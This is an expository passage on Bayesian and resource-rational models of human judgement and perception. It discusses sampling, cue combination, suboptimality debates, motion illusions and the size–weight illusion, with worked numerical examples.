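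It can be sensible to stop after a single sample. Suppose you must choose between two options, and the better one has a 70% chance of being right. If you imagine one outcome and act on it, you will be right 58% of the time. Taking five samples and going with the majority raises that only to 63%. If acting takes ten seconds and each sample takes one, you will make about 3.2 correct choices a minute with one sample and 2.5 with five. Edward Vul and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under reasonable assumptions about time, very few samples per decision can bring the most reward in the long run. It is worth drawing more samples when they are quick or when a single mistake would be disastrous.

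Lieder and Griffiths turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, resource-rational analysis. It follows the steps of Anderson's rational analysis but makes the mind's limits part of the problem. The investigator specifies which operations a mind could carry out and how much time and computation each would take, then works out which procedure best balances accuracy against these demands. Levy objects that good use of limited resources is not what philosophers mean by Bayesian rationality, but the method can predict errors whether or not we call them rational.

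### Who decides how many samples?

A more practical objection is that sampling models give the investigator extra choices. In addition to the prior and likelihood of a standard Bayesian model, they need a number of samples, a stopping rule and sometimes a starting point, none of which anyone can observe directly.

The Bayesian sampler's settings cannot be recovered from average judgments, because ten samples with b at 1 give the same averages as five samples with b at 0.5. When Zhu and colleagues compared the models, they allowed anything from 1 to 250 samples, and the result depended on the limit. To explain why people commit the conjunction fallacy more often when they choose between two statements than when they estimate each probability, they suggest that having to give an exact number leads people to draw more samples. That is plausible, but if people had made fewer errors when choosing,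 someone could have suggested the opposite.

The choice of where a search starts gives the investigator similar freedom. People estimate different probabilities for death from "heart attack, cancer and other natural causes" and death from "natural causes", though the two mean the same thing. Their estimates tend to rise when the examples are typical and fall when they are unusual. A search that starts from the examples and stops early can produce either result, so the model makes a definite prediction only if the investigator decides beforehand which examples are typical.

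Resource-rational analysis is meant to remove some of this freedom by calculating the best number of samples from the time or effort each one takes. But the investigator must then put a value on that time or effort, and picking whichever value fits the data is an indirect way of choosing the number of samples. Zhu and colleagues leave for future work how the number of samples should depend on a question's difficulty.

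Independent measurements of b and N would help more. Zhu and colleagues estimated b from how often written English uses phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely", and got 0.27. With that value, the average judgments in the earlier example are 0.073 for the single event and 0.095 for the conjunction, so the model still predicts the fallacy. It should also be possible to estimate N, the number of samples, from how much a person's answers vary. If b is 1, a person who repeatedly judges an event with a probability of 0.5 should give answers that typically differ from their average by about 0.13 when she draws 10 samples and by about 0.08 when she draws 40. An investigator who measured N this way before predicting how often the same person would commit the conjunction fallacy could no longer choose N to suit the result.

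## Does perception weigh uncertain signals as Bayes' rule requires?

Perception allows a cleaner test than probability judgement because experimenters can measure some of a model's settings in advance. They can measure how reliable each of a person's senses is on its own and then, without adjusting the model further, predict how the person will combine them.

### Combining two estimates

Suppose Clara looks at a wooden block while holding it between finger and thumb. Her visual estimate of its height is 55 mm, and such estimates have a standard deviation of 1 mm. Her estimate by touch is 53 mm, with a standard deviation of 2 mm. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, and she has no prior expectation about the height, then under Bayes' theorem she should multiply the two likelihood curves. The peak of the product is an average of the two estimates, each weighted in proportion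 to its reliability, which is 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

The reliability of sight is 1 and that of touch is 1/4, so sight gets a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8, and touch gets 0.2:

(0.8 × 55) + (0.2 × 53) = 54.6 mm

The reliabilities add up to 1.25, so the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√1.25, or 0.89 mm, compared with 1 mm for sight alone. The gain is largest when the two signals are equally reliable. If both had a standard deviation of 1 mm, combining them would reduce it to 0.71 mm. If touch had a standard deviation of 4 mm, the combined estimate's would be 0.97 mm, and an experimenter would struggle to detect the benefit.

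### A ridge seen and felt

Psychologists had long known that vision often overrides touch. When people grasp a square while looking at it through a lens that makes it look rectangular, they perceive a rectangle. Ernst and Banks (2002) proposed that vision overrides touch in such cases because it is more reliable, and that touch should override vision if vision is poor enough.

Four people judged the height of a raised bar, which was 55 mm on average. They saw a three-dimensional image of it made of random dots, while two robotic devices pushed back against their thumb and index finger as if the bar were really there. A mirror hid the hand, so the bar could look one height and feel another. The experimenters made vision less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, with four levels of this noise.

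The experimenters first measured each sense alone. People saw or felt two bars, for a second each, and said which was taller. They then calculated a threshold, the extra height at which people called a bar taller 84% of the time. This threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of a person's estimates. For touch, it was about 8.5% of the bar's height. For vision, it rose from about 4% without noise to 20% with the most noise.

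These thresholds determine how an ideal observer would combine the two senses. The rounded averages imply that its weight on vision would fall from about 0.82 without noise to about 0.15 with the most noise. Its threshold with both senses would be about 3.6% without noise and 7.8% with the most, in each case lower than with the better sense alone.

Finally, people looked at and felt the bars at the same time. One bar in each pair was the same height to both senses, while the other's seen and felt heights could differ by up to 6 mm. Suppose the second bar looked 58 mm high and felt 52 mm high. The person was giving vision a weight of 5/6 if it seemed as tall as an ordinary 57 mm bar, or 1/6 if it seemed as tall as a 53 mm one.

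Both the weights and the thresholds were close to the predictions. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so people must have adjusted the weights within the one second that each bar was present. They got no feedback, and none of them noticed that the bars sometimes looked different from how they felt.

The experiment is impressive because the researchers predicted two separate quantities from measurements of each sense alone. But it had only four participants, and it does not show that the nervous system calculates variances. Ernst and Banks suggest a simpler mechanism, in which some neurons respond most to particular seen heights and others to particular felt heights. Visual noise would spread activity over more of the visual neurons. If the brain multiplied the two patterns of activity, the peak of the product would move towards the felt height without anything in the brain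 representing a weight.

### Learning where the cursor will be

Clara had no prior expectation about the block, but people in the experiment reported in *Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (Körding and Wolpert, 2004) acquired a prior by practice. Ten people slid a finger 20 cm to a target without seeing their hand. A cursor represented the finger, but at the start of each movement it disappeared and shifted sideways, on average 1 cm to the right with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. Halfway to the target, the cursor either stayed hidden or flashed up for a tenth of a second as a sharp dot, a small cloud of dots or a larger cloud. People saw where the cursor finished only when it had flashed up as a sharp dot.

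A prior works like one more estimate, with its own reliability. Suppose the cursor seems to have shifted by 2 cm, and the prior has a mean of 1 cm and a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. If the visual estimate also has a standard deviation of 0.5 cm, the two are equally reliable, and the best estimate is halfway between them, at 1.5 cm. If blur raises the visual estimate's standard deviation to 1 cm, the prior is four times as reliable, and the best estimate is 1.2 cm.

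Two simpler strategies would produce different results. A person who trusted the flash completely would hit the target on average at every level of blur, but with more scatter as the blur increased. A person who had learned a fixed correction from the sharp-dot trials would apply it to the blurred trials too, and so would lean towards 1 cm by the same amount in every condition.

After 1,000 practice trials, people relied more on the average shift as the feedback got worse, as the Bayesian model predicts. For each extra centimetre of shift, they left about 0.33 cm uncorrected with a sharp dot, 0.58 cm with the small cloud and 0.69 cm with the large one. With no feedback, they pointed 0.97 cm to the left of the target, which almost exactly cancelled the average shift. Six other people practised with shifts that clustered around two values 4 cm apart, and their corrections followed the more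 complicated curve that the model predicts for this prior.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because Körding and Wolpert could not measure people's uncertainty about the flash separately and instead inferred it from the same errors the model was meant to explain. The model therefore predicted that the uncorrected part would grow with blur, but not by how much, and they describe the match as qualitative. An approximate replication with seven people again found that people relied more on the learned average when feedback was poor, although a sharp dot and a small cloud had similar effects.

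*On Bayesian integration in sensorimotor learning* (Duffy, Igan and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the original data trial by trial and disputed the Bayesian interpretation. On trials without a flash, people corrected their pointing by a further 0.29 cm when the last shift they had seen was 1 cm larger. The running average of all the shifts they had seen had no detectable effect, so Duffy and colleagues concluded that people had a recency bias and had not learned the distribution.

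The recency effect seems real, but the conclusion is too strong. A running average hardly changes after a thousand trials, so this analysis could not have detected its influence. And if people had only copied the last shift, an extra centimetre of shift would have changed their correction by a full centimetre. The result is consistent with someone keeping an average that gives recent trials more weight. Such a person has learned roughly where the cursor tends to be, though perhaps not how much its position varies.

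Duffy and colleagues also argue that people responded more to blurred feedback than to sharp. Their evidence is that the cursor's final position, as people would have judged it from the flash, varied more with the flash's position when the flash was blurred. But someone who trusted the flash completely would bring the cursor to the target wherever the flash had appeared, so more variation suggests that people used the blurred feedback less.

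### Where people fall short

Results like these led some researchers to describe human perception as close to optimal in general. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, collected the contrary evidence and found suboptimal behaviour in every kind of task they examined. They count behaviour as suboptimal if it departs from what a standard set of assumptions prescribes, including that the observer adopts the experimenter's prior and payoffs and has Gaussian noise.

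Some departures from Bayes' rule occur in the simplest tasks. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed an experiment in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise, over four sessions of 480 trials each. The two tilts were equally common, so there was no reason to favour either answer. Yet in 57 of the 68 sessions the participant gave one answer significantly too often, and each person's bias was fairly stable from day to day. Such biases can cancel out in a group average, which may then look optimal even when most members' judgements are not.

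People also adjust too little when one answer becomes more likely or more profitable. In Maloney and Zhang's signal detection example, the best cut-off is higher when the signal appears on only a third of trials. People typically move their cut-off in the right direction but not far enough, much as they give too little weight to base rates in word problems. They usually adjust less to unequal payoffs than to unequal frequencies.

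One explanation is that adjusting fully brings little gain. In that example, an observer with the best cut-off is right about 73.0% of the time, and one who moves only halfway to it is right 72.1% of the time. Someone who learns by trying different cut-offs would need a great many trials to notice the difference. Another explanation, which applies only to payoffs, is that people care about being right as well as the reward.

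A third kind of failure concerns speed. Suppose there is a 1.5-second pause between trials. A person who answers in half a second and is right 80% of the time gets 24 right answers a minute. One who takes a second and is right 88% of the time gets only 21. When people can earn more by answering faster, they usually take too long. They also spend longer on difficult trials than on easy ones, though they would earn more by doing the opposite. But when misses matter most, as in searching mammograms for tumours or luggage for weapons, even trained searchers stop too soon and miss too many rare targets.

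People's confidence in their perceptual judgements is also imperfect. They tend to be overconfident in hard tasks and underconfident in easy ones. Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau devised a measure that equals 1 if a person's confidence reflects all the information behind the choice, and they found a value of 0.77. Confidence in one judgement also affects confidence in the next, even when the two are about different things, such as a letter and a colour.

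Even cue combination is often suboptimal. In one experiment on locating objects by sight and sound, people treated vision as more reliable than it was. In some other experiments, they did no better with two signals than with the more reliable one alone. Children generally do not combine signals optimally until they are about 10. Rahnev and Denison suspect that such failures are underreported, because researchers in this field expect to find optimal behaviour.

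### Should anyone ask whether perception is optimal?

Rahnev and Denison think researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal, though they do not conclude that it is bad. They think the answer depends on what we hold fixed. If we allow any prior and any cost function, someone who does worse because she refuses to believe the experimenter's stated frequencies may still be optimal. If we judge only the decision rule, even an observer who closes her eyes and guesses is optimal, since nobody can do better than guess without a signal. And if we include time, boredom and energy, nobody knows enough to calculate the best behaviour.

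They recommend building observer models instead. A researcher should state what the model assumes about the observer's noise, prior, costs and decision rule, and give none of these special status. The researcher should then compare the model with rivals and test each assumption in new experiments. For example, if people seem to answer slowly because they value accuracy for its own sake, the researcher should check whether the same preference predicts their behaviour in another task. The eventual aim is one standard model that predicts behaviour across many tasks, whether or not it is Bayesian.

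In *Credo for optimality*, one of the replies the journal published alongside the article, Stocker accepts much of this but objects to giving up the hypothesis that perception is optimal. Assuming optimality lets a researcher derive a precise prediction for a new task before collecting any data, and Stocker argues that no other general hypothesis about perception can do this. The claim that people are suboptimal, for example, yields no specific prediction. Stocker also distinguishes an ideal observer, limited only by the information it receives, from an optimal one, which is limited by its own resources too. Researchers have only begun to study those resource limits, so on this view it is too early to say whether perception is optimal.

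Stocker's main example is the perception of tilt. People often see a line a few degrees from vertical as more tilted than it is. A simple Bayesian model predicts that the line should look closer to vertical than it is, because vertical and horizontal lines are especially common. Wei and Stocker explained the discrepancy by assuming that the visual system has limited capacity and devotes most of it to common orientations. It would then represent lines near vertical finely and other lines more coarsely. The likelihood for a slightly tilted line therefore has a longer tail on the side away from vertical, which can push the estimate away from vertical by more than the prior pulls it back.

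Summerfield and Li, in *Perceptual suboptimality*, similarly argue that many perceptual distortions help a biological system represent and process information efficiently. For instance, people who judge the average of several items give too little weight to extreme ones. This may be a side effect of being most sensitive to values near the middle, where most of the items lie. Summerfield and Li agree that asking whether people are optimal is not useful, but they want to know why distortions exist, which a list of faulty priors and decision rules does not explain.

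These explanations are promising. Stocker expects most of the failures on Rahnev and Denison's list to turn out to be optimal once we know the right constraints, but no single failure could refute that expectation, since there may always be another constraint to discover. A proposed constraint is more convincing if it also predicts something it was not designed to explain. Wei and Stocker's constraint, for example, predicts a general relationship between how biased people's estimates are and how finely they can tell stimuli apart.

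The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rahnev and Denison still think it is useful to compare people with an optimal model when all its assumptions are explicit, and Stocker agrees that researchers should compare models by how well they predict behaviour. In another reply, Talis Bachmann doubts that any general model will succeed, because people differ too much in their biology and in how strongly expectations affect what they see.

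### Newer tests of cue combination

Several recent experiments have followed the logic of Ernst and Banks with more people and preregistered analyses. In *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019) asked 36 people to locate sights and sounds. Having both signals improved people's precision by about the predicted amount, but they gave vision significantly more weight than its reliability justified.

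These two findings are compatible because precision depends only slightly on the exact weights. If two signals each have a standard deviation of 1, equal weights give a combined standard deviation of 0.71, while weights of 0.65 and 0.35 give 0.74. An experiment that measured only precision could easily miss such an error in the weights.

A person can also have the right weights without combining the signals. Suppose Clara relied on sight alone 80% of the time and touch alone 20% of the time. Her average answer would still be 54.6 mm, but her answers would vary more than if she had always used sight. So people whose weights follow reliability may only be switching between signals. Stronger evidence that they combine the signals is that their answers vary less than they would with the better signal alone.

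*Cue combination and individual differences during weight judgements* (Kristiansen, Scheller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people judge weight more precisely when they have two signals instead of one. Thirty people compared the weights of jars of sand by seeing how full they were, holding them without looking, or doing both. As a group, they were more precise with both signals than with the better one alone, but less precise than Bayes' rule predicts. Twenty-four people did better with the second signal, and six did worse.

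A shortfall like this does not necessarily mean that people weighted the signals badly. The prediction assumes that the errors in the two signals are independent, and *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* points out that this is not always true. If two equally reliable signals have errors with a correlation of 0.5, perfect weighting reduces the standard deviation by only 13%, instead of the 29% predicted for independent errors.

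The rule also assumes that both signals come from the same thing. Clara's two estimates differed by 2 mm, which is normal given her usual errors. If they had differed by 10 mm, she would have had good reason to suspect that she was touching one block and seeing another, and averaging would have been a mistake. Roach, Heron and McGraw (2006), in *Resolving multisensory conflict*, found a similar pattern when people judged the rate of flashes or sounds. As the two rates diverged, the one people were trying to ignore influenced them less and less, until it had no effect. This contradicts the simple averaging rule but fits a Bayesian model that allows for both possibilities.

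In the largest of these experiments, *Learning new perceptual skills* (Scheller, Aston and colleagues, 2026) tested 78 people on judging depth. The two familiar signals were the difference between the two eyes' images and the apparent size of an object. People also spent about an hour learning a new one, a tone whose pitch depended on distance.

| | Two familiar signals | One familiar, one new |
|---|---|---|
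| Average precision | Close to optimal | No better than the better signal |
| People who gained from the second signal | 52 of 70 | 31 of 63 |
| People who relied less on a signal when it became noisier | 56 of 60 | 50 of 55 |

With the new signal, people adjusted their weights but did not gain precision on average, which suggests that many were switching between signals rather than combining them. Even with the familiar signals, 18 of the 70 people gained no precision, although the group as a whole was close to optimal.

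It is hard to tell whether those 18 people really perceive depth differently. Scheller and colleagues measured the gains again in a later session and concluded that people differ reliably. But stable differences between people accounted for only about 24% of the variation in the gains from familiar signals, so someone who gained nothing in one session might well have gained in another. The researchers advise caution even about the 24% figure because their statistical model often failed to converge.

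## Can perceptual illusions result from good inference?

People misjudge some patterns in the same direction every time, even when they know about the illusion. These consistent errors do not necessarily mean that their visual system works badly, because a Bayesian estimate also errs in a predictable direction whenever its prior has any influence. This happens because the estimate falls somewhere between the signal and what is usual.

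Suppose an object moves to the right at 8 degrees of visual angle per second. (A thumb at arm's length is about 2 degrees wide.) The observer's prior for velocity is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4, and leftward velocities count as negative. If the object has high contrast, meaning that it stands out clearly from its background, the signal might have a standard deviation of 1. If it is faint, the standard deviation might be 3. The observer weights signal and prior by their reliabilities, as Clara did with sight and touch. When the signal happens to be accurate, the estimates are:

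High contrast: 8 × 1 / (1 + 1/16) = 7.5

Low contrast: 8 × (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/16) = 5.1

An estimate of 5.1 degrees per second is far too low for an object moving at 8. An observer who relied on the faint signal alone, without the prior, would be right on average about this object, but she would do worse than the Bayesian overall. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 3 degrees per second at every speed, while the Bayesian's is 2.4, averaged over all the velocities in the prior. The Bayesian's typical error is about 2.1 for an object moving at 2 degrees per second and about 3.5 for one moving at 8. It exceeds 3 only for objects moving faster than about 6.4 degrees per second, and if the prior is accurate, only 11% of objects move that fast. An experimenter who shows people a faint pattern moving at 8 degrees per second is therefore testing them at a speed where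 the Bayesian method does worse, even though it does better overall.

### A prior for slow speeds

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, used this idea to explain a family of illusions. Researchers had usually treated such illusions as by-products of an imprecise neural mechanism, as Geisler noted in a commentary on the paper. Weiss and colleagues' model assumes only that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow movements are more common than fast ones.

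The model also has to deal with an ambiguity called the aperture problem. When a straight edge crosses a small region of the image, movement along the edge's length doesn't change how the region looks, so only movement at right angles to the edge is visible. One edge is therefore compatible with many velocities, which form a straight line on a graph of horizontal against vertical velocity.

In the model, each edge produces a likelihood that is highest along such a line and blurred on either side. The ideal observer multiplies together the likelihoods from every part of the image and a prior centred on zero, then takes the peak of the result. The blur is inversely proportional to contrast, so the drop from 7.5 to 5.1 in the example corresponds to cutting the contrast to a third. The only free parameter is the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior.

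When a thin rhombus slides horizontally, people see it move horizontally if its contrast is high but diagonally if its contrast is low. They see a fat rhombus move roughly horizontally in both cases. The sides of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so their lines on the graph nearly coincide. The lines are sharp at high contrast and still cross at a single point, the true velocity. Low contrast blurs them, so they overlap along a long stretch, and the prior favours the slowest velocity in that stretch, which is diagonal.

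Suppose the rhombus moves at 8 degrees per second, and the directions perpendicular to its sides are 40° and 60° away from its true direction. With the same prior as before, the ideal observer's estimate of the direction is off by more than 40° when the signal standard deviation is 3 for each pair of sides, but by about 1° when it is 0.2. If the sides met at right angles, the estimate would be too slow but in the correct direction.

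Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of faint rhombuses that ranged from thin to fat, and the directions people reported changed gradually, much as the model predicts. The researchers chose the free parameter to fit the data, but no value of it would make people more accurate about thin rhombuses than fat ones, or about faint rhombuses than bold ones. The model also reproduces several effects that other laboratories had found, mostly with gratings (sets of parallel stripes) and plaids (two gratings laid across each other):

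| Pattern | What people see |
|---|---|
| Two gratings moving at the same speed | The fainter one looks slower |
| Plaid with one grating fainter than the other | The plaid seems to move too much in the bolder grating's direction |
| Faint slanted line | It seems to move at right angles to itself, sometimes down when it is really moving up |
| Faint plaid whose true direction lies outside the directions of its two gratings | It seems to move about 55° off course |
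| The same kind of plaid with a wider angle between the gratings | The error shrinks |

One prior covers all these patterns, which is impressive because earlier theories needed different rules for different patterns. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* adds that the prior makes the model more accurate on average with naturalistic images. But Weiss and colleagues set the free parameter separately for each experiment, and the model did not fit the simplest illusion closely. How much slower a faint grating looks than a higher-contrast one depends almost entirely on the ratio of their contrasts, but in the model it also depends on how high both contrasts are. The fit improved when other researchers measured how each person perceived contrast and put those values into the model.

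Weiss and colleagues also proposed a more demanding test. If each person has one value of the free parameter, someone who greatly underestimates the speed of faint gratings should also make larger errors about the direction of plaids.

Others have applied the prior to new illusions. *A Bayesian Model of Perceived Head-Centered Velocity during Smooth Pursuit Eye Movement* applies it to errors people make while their eyes follow a moving object. Goldreich and Tong (2013), in *Prediction, Postdiction, and Perceptual Length Contraction*, applied it to touch. In the "cutaneous rabbit" illusion, quick taps at two places on the skin seem to hop from one place to the other. If fast movement is improbable, two taps in quick succession are likely to be closer together than the sensory signals indicate, so a Bayesian observer perceives a shorter distance between them.

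### Recovering a person's prior

Weiss and colleagues chose a bell-shaped prior because it made the mathematics easy, and they had no direct evidence for it. Measuring someone's illusions isn't enough to find her real prior, because a strong prior with a precise signal can produce the same bias as a weak prior with a noisy one. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, separated the two by also using how much a person's judgements vary. If the prior is smooth, then approximately:

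bias = slope of the logarithm of the prior × variance of the signal

Suppose two people both underestimate the same speed by 1 unit. The first person's signals have a standard deviation of 2, so her log prior must fall by 0.25 per unit of speed, which means each extra unit lowers the prior probability by about 22%. The second person's signals have a standard deviation of 1, so his log prior must fall by 1 per unit, a drop in probability of about 63%. Repeating the calculation at many speeds gives the slope of each person's log prior at those speeds, and the slopes together give the prior's shape.

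Five people looked at two gratings side by side for a second and said which moved faster. They did this 80 times for each of 72 combinations of speed and contrast. All five had priors that were highest at the slowest speed and fell steadily, which supports the central assumption of the earlier model. But the priors gave much more probability to high speeds than a bell curve does. For some of the five, the bell-shaped models predicted the answers little better than chance, partly because the procedure concentrated on pairs that were hard to tell apart. The new model, with 18 adjustable parameters, predicted the answers almost as well as a set of separate curves with 144.

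This good fit does not show that people actually have this prior, because Stocker and Simoncelli inferred it from the same judgements it then explained. They recognized this and suggested using the prior inferred from each person's judgements to predict that person's performance on other motion tasks. They also warned that a failed prediction might be hard to interpret, because a person could have different priors for different parts of the visual field.

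### When faint patterns look faster

A prior whose probability always falls as speed increases can only make things look slower, especially at low contrast. A faint pattern should therefore never look faster than a bold one moving at the same speed. In 1982 the psychologist Peter Thompson reported that it sometimes did, for gratings whose stripes passed a given point more than eight times a second. Weiss and colleagues set this aside because Thompson had later failed to reproduce it with a stricter method and had attributed it to the original procedure. But Thompson, Brooks and Hammett then confirmed it in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast* (2005).

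Hassan and Hammett (2015), in *Perceptual biases are inconsistent with Bayesian encoding of speed*, found the effect again in five people. Faint gratings looked slower than bold ones when up to eight stripes passed each second, and faster when sixteen did. When the participants wore filters that made the screen ten times dimmer, the change came at a lower rate, and faint and bold gratings looked equally fast at eight stripes a second.

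The authors favour an older explanation without a prior. The visual system may have one channel that responds most to slow flicker and another that responds most to fast flicker, and judge speed from the ratio of the fast channel's response to the slow channel's. Lowering the contrast reduces the weaker response by a larger proportion. Suppose a slow grating produces responses of 4 in the fast channel and 10 in the slow one, a ratio of 0.4. If low contrast reduces them to 2 and 8, the ratio drops to 0.25 and the grating looks slower. For a fast grating, the responses might instead fall from 10 and 4 to 8 and 2, so the ratio rises from 2.5 to 4 and the grating looks faster. If dim light weakens the slow channel more than the fast one, as recordings from the retina suggest, the speed above which low contrast makes gratings look faster should be lower in dim light, as it was.

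The first of two main Bayesian replies comes from Stocker and Simoncelli, who did not find the effect themselves but noted that their model could fit it with a prior that rises again at high speeds. By their formula, a rising prior produces an upward bias. But such a prior should affect all patterns moving at a given speed, and the evidence does not fit this prediction well. Hassan and Hammett's stripes were narrow, so sixteen a second corresponds to only 8 degrees per second. Stocker and Simoncelli tested speeds up to 12 degrees per second, with gratings that mixed wide and narrow stripes, and nobody saw the faint ones as faster. Unless the participants in the two studies had very different priors, a prior for speed alone cannot explain both results.

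The other reply is to combine the theories. In *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception*, Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès (2014) added a ratio stage to Stocker and Simoncelli's Bayesian model. The combined model fitted their own measurements better than the Bayesian part alone, but it has ten free parameters, and Hassan and Hammett object that the best-fitting values make the two channels physiologically implausible.

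The Bayesian explanation also requires low contrast to make the signal noisier, which is disputed. Hassan and Hammett found that people could tell similar speeds apart equally well at low and high contrast, but with only five participants, this is weak evidence of no difference. Stocker and Simoncelli's estimates of the noise did rise as contrast fell, although they inferred the noise partly from the biases in perceived speed.

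Yu, Kemp and Domini (2026), in *Does contrast modulate estimation noise in visual speed perception?*, asked people to compare the speeds of a faint grating and a bold one, keeping one speed fixed and varying the other. They reasoned that if contrast affects only noise, it should not matter which grating varies, because noise from both affects every comparison. But people needed larger changes in speed when the faint grating varied. Yu and colleagues suggest that low contrast instead makes perceived speed rise less with real speed. A slow-speed prior has the same effect, so this doesn't settle the matter. In the example at the start, each extra unit of real speed adds 0.94 to the estimate at high contrast and only 0.64 at low contrast.

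### The smaller box feels heavier

The disputed cases with fast gratings are one exception to a general pull towards slow speeds. In other illusions, perception regularly moves away from what people expect. The best known is the size–weight illusion, which scientists have studied since the 1890s. If two boxes have the same weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier, even though people expect it to be lighter.

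In the size-weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy boxes feels heavier, which is the reverse of what a simple Bayesian model predicts. Suppose both boxes weigh 400 grams, and from their sizes a person expects the small one to weigh 200 grams and the large one 600. If her expectation and her sense of touch are equally reliable, the small box should feel like 300 grams and the large one like 500. The illusion also persists when people know that the weights are equal, and after their hands have learned to lift both boxes with the right force.

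In 2010 Jordan Brayanov and Maurice Smith called the illusion "anti-Bayesian" because, when people compared the weights of two objects, their judgements shifted away from what they expected. The researchers also had people hold an object on one hand and lift it off with the other, which requires the supporting hand to relax by the right amount. The movements of that hand implied weight estimates that were biased towards expectation, as Bayes' rule requires. Brayanov and Smith concluded that the nervous system combines expectations with evidence in two different ways.

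Peters, Ma and Shams (2016), in *The Size-Weight Illusion is not anti-Bayesian after all*, argued that the simple model leaves out density. In their model, the brain considers three hypotheses: the two objects are equally dense, the smaller is denser, or the larger is denser. Suppose one box has half the volume of the other. If they are equally dense, the smaller box should weigh half as much. Under the second hypothesis, it might be 2.2 times as dense, which would make it 10% heavier. The feeling of two roughly equal weights fits the second hypothesis much better than the first. The brain therefore gives the second hypothesis more credence, which pulls the final estimate towards "the smaller one is slightly heavier".

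The explanation depends on that last detail, because if the smaller box were only dense enough to weigh the same under the second hypothesis, there would be no reason for it to feel heavier. Peters and colleagues chose the relevant settings by hand, partly guided by measurements of everyday objects, and showed that the model still produced the illusion when they changed those settings moderately.

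They also derived a new prediction, that people who expect a greater difference in density should feel a stronger illusion. They told 30 people that the smaller of two cubes would be denser, without saying by how much, and asked them to guess the relative weights without touching the cubes. A day or two later the same people lifted cubes of equal weight. Those who had guessed that the smaller cube would be heavier by a larger margin generally felt a stronger illusion. The correlation was significant for five of the six pairs of sizes and borderline for the other. This is better evidence than a fit to known results, but the correlation has a simpler explanation. Both tasks asked for a ratio, so someone who tends to give extreme ratios would do so both times.

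*The material-weight illusion is a Bayes-optimal percept under competing density priors* (Peters, Zhang and Shams, 2018) extended the model to a related effect, in which a cube that looks like metal feels lighter than an equally heavy cube that looks like polystyrene.

### Repulsion from efficient coding

Xue-Xin Wei and Alan Stocker offer another way to reconcile such illusions with Bayesian inference. They use efficient coding, which means representing common values more precisely than rare ones, to explain why slightly tilted lines look more tilted than they are.

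Suppose the visual system records tilt on a scale with steps at 1°, 4°, 9° and 16° from vertical. An efficient system spaces the steps so that a line is equally likely to belong to any of them, which puts them closer together near vertical. A reading of 4° is correct half the time. A quarter of the time the line is really one step lower, at 1°, and a quarter of the time one step higher, at 9°. The best estimate under squared error is the mean:

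(0.25 × 1) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.25 × 9) = 4.5°

The estimate moves away from vertical even though vertical lines are the most common. The spacing of the steps already reflects the prior, so the prior does not favour any one step. The wider gap on the far side then shifts the mean further from vertical. The result also depends on the loss function, since an observer who reported the most probable step would answer 4°.

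This account predicts a relationship between bias and discrimination that could easily have turned out to be false. In Wei and Stocker's formula, the bias is proportional to the slope of the squared discrimination threshold, the smallest difference a person can reliably detect. Estimates should therefore shift in the direction in which discrimination gets worse. Bays (2024), in *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics*, reports that this relationship holds for a wide range of stimuli.

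Efficient coding also predicts that people's biases will change if their surroundings do. According to Bays, biases changed in Taylor and Bays (2018), *Efficient Coding in Visual Working Memory Accounts for Stimulus-Specific Variations in Recall*, after people had seen mostly oblique lines.

A third prediction is that the effect of noise depends on its source. *An efficient Bayesian observer model of attractive and repulsive temporal context effects* explains that variation in the stimulus itself, such as a patch of lines with mixed tilts, should only strengthen the pull towards the prior, whereas noise inside the nervous system, for instance from a very brief presentation, can push estimates away from it.

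The same combination can explain some effects of recent experience. People's estimates tend to move towards what they have just seen and away from what they saw longer ago. *A Bayesian and efficient observer model* shows that a Bayesian observer can reproduce both tendencies with efficient coding but not without it. Some repulsive biases, however, may arise after perception. When people judge which way they are moving, their errors depend partly on the range of answers the experimenter allows. *A linear perception-action mapping accounts for response range-dependent biases in heading estimation* explains this by adding a stage to the model in which people convert what they perceive into a response.

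A theory that allows both attraction and repulsion needs a way to predict which will occur. In 2024 Michael Hahn and Wei derived a general formula in which the bias is the sum of three parts: attraction to the prior, repulsion from values that the system encodes precisely, and a shift away from the ends of a limited range. The formula makes definite predictions if researchers measure the precision of encoding separately, for example from discrimination thresholds, but it can fit a bias in either direction if they adjust the prior and the precision freely.

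### Weighing the explanations

Bays applied efficient coding to the size–weight illusion. Larger everyday objects tend to be heavier, so a large box that weighs 350 grams is light for its size. Boxes of that size that weigh even less are rarer, and an efficient system would represent their weights less precisely. The likelihood therefore has a longer tail on the light side, and the large box feels too light. For a small box of the same weight, the longer tail is on the heavy side, so that box feels too heavy.

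Bays fitted this model to Peters and colleagues' data. The model captured some patterns that their density model had missed. For example, the illusion was stronger for heavier cubes, and it usually differed between two pairs of cubes with the same ratio of volumes. The model predicted both the bias and the variability of people's answers, although it underestimated some of the differences in variability among the lighter cubes.

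The fitted prior is a problem because, on a logarithmic scale, it allows a range of weights for each size about nine times as wide as the range Bays found among real objects. Bays suggests that people may have only weak expectations about unfamiliar cubes, or may misjudge their volume. Either could be true, but the further the prior is from the measured objects, the less those objects can explain the illusion.

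In *The size-weight illusion and beyond*, Pisu, Graf and Adams (2025) gave both models a harder test, using pairs of cubes that varied in weight as well as size. Thirty people lifted 105 different pairs and estimated the weight of each cube. The density model predicts that when two densities are nearly equal, people should perceive them as even closer, so the illusion should reverse. But the smaller cube felt heavier in every pair of equal weights, however small the difference in size. Across all the pairs, the density model explained only about 41% of the variation in the biases.

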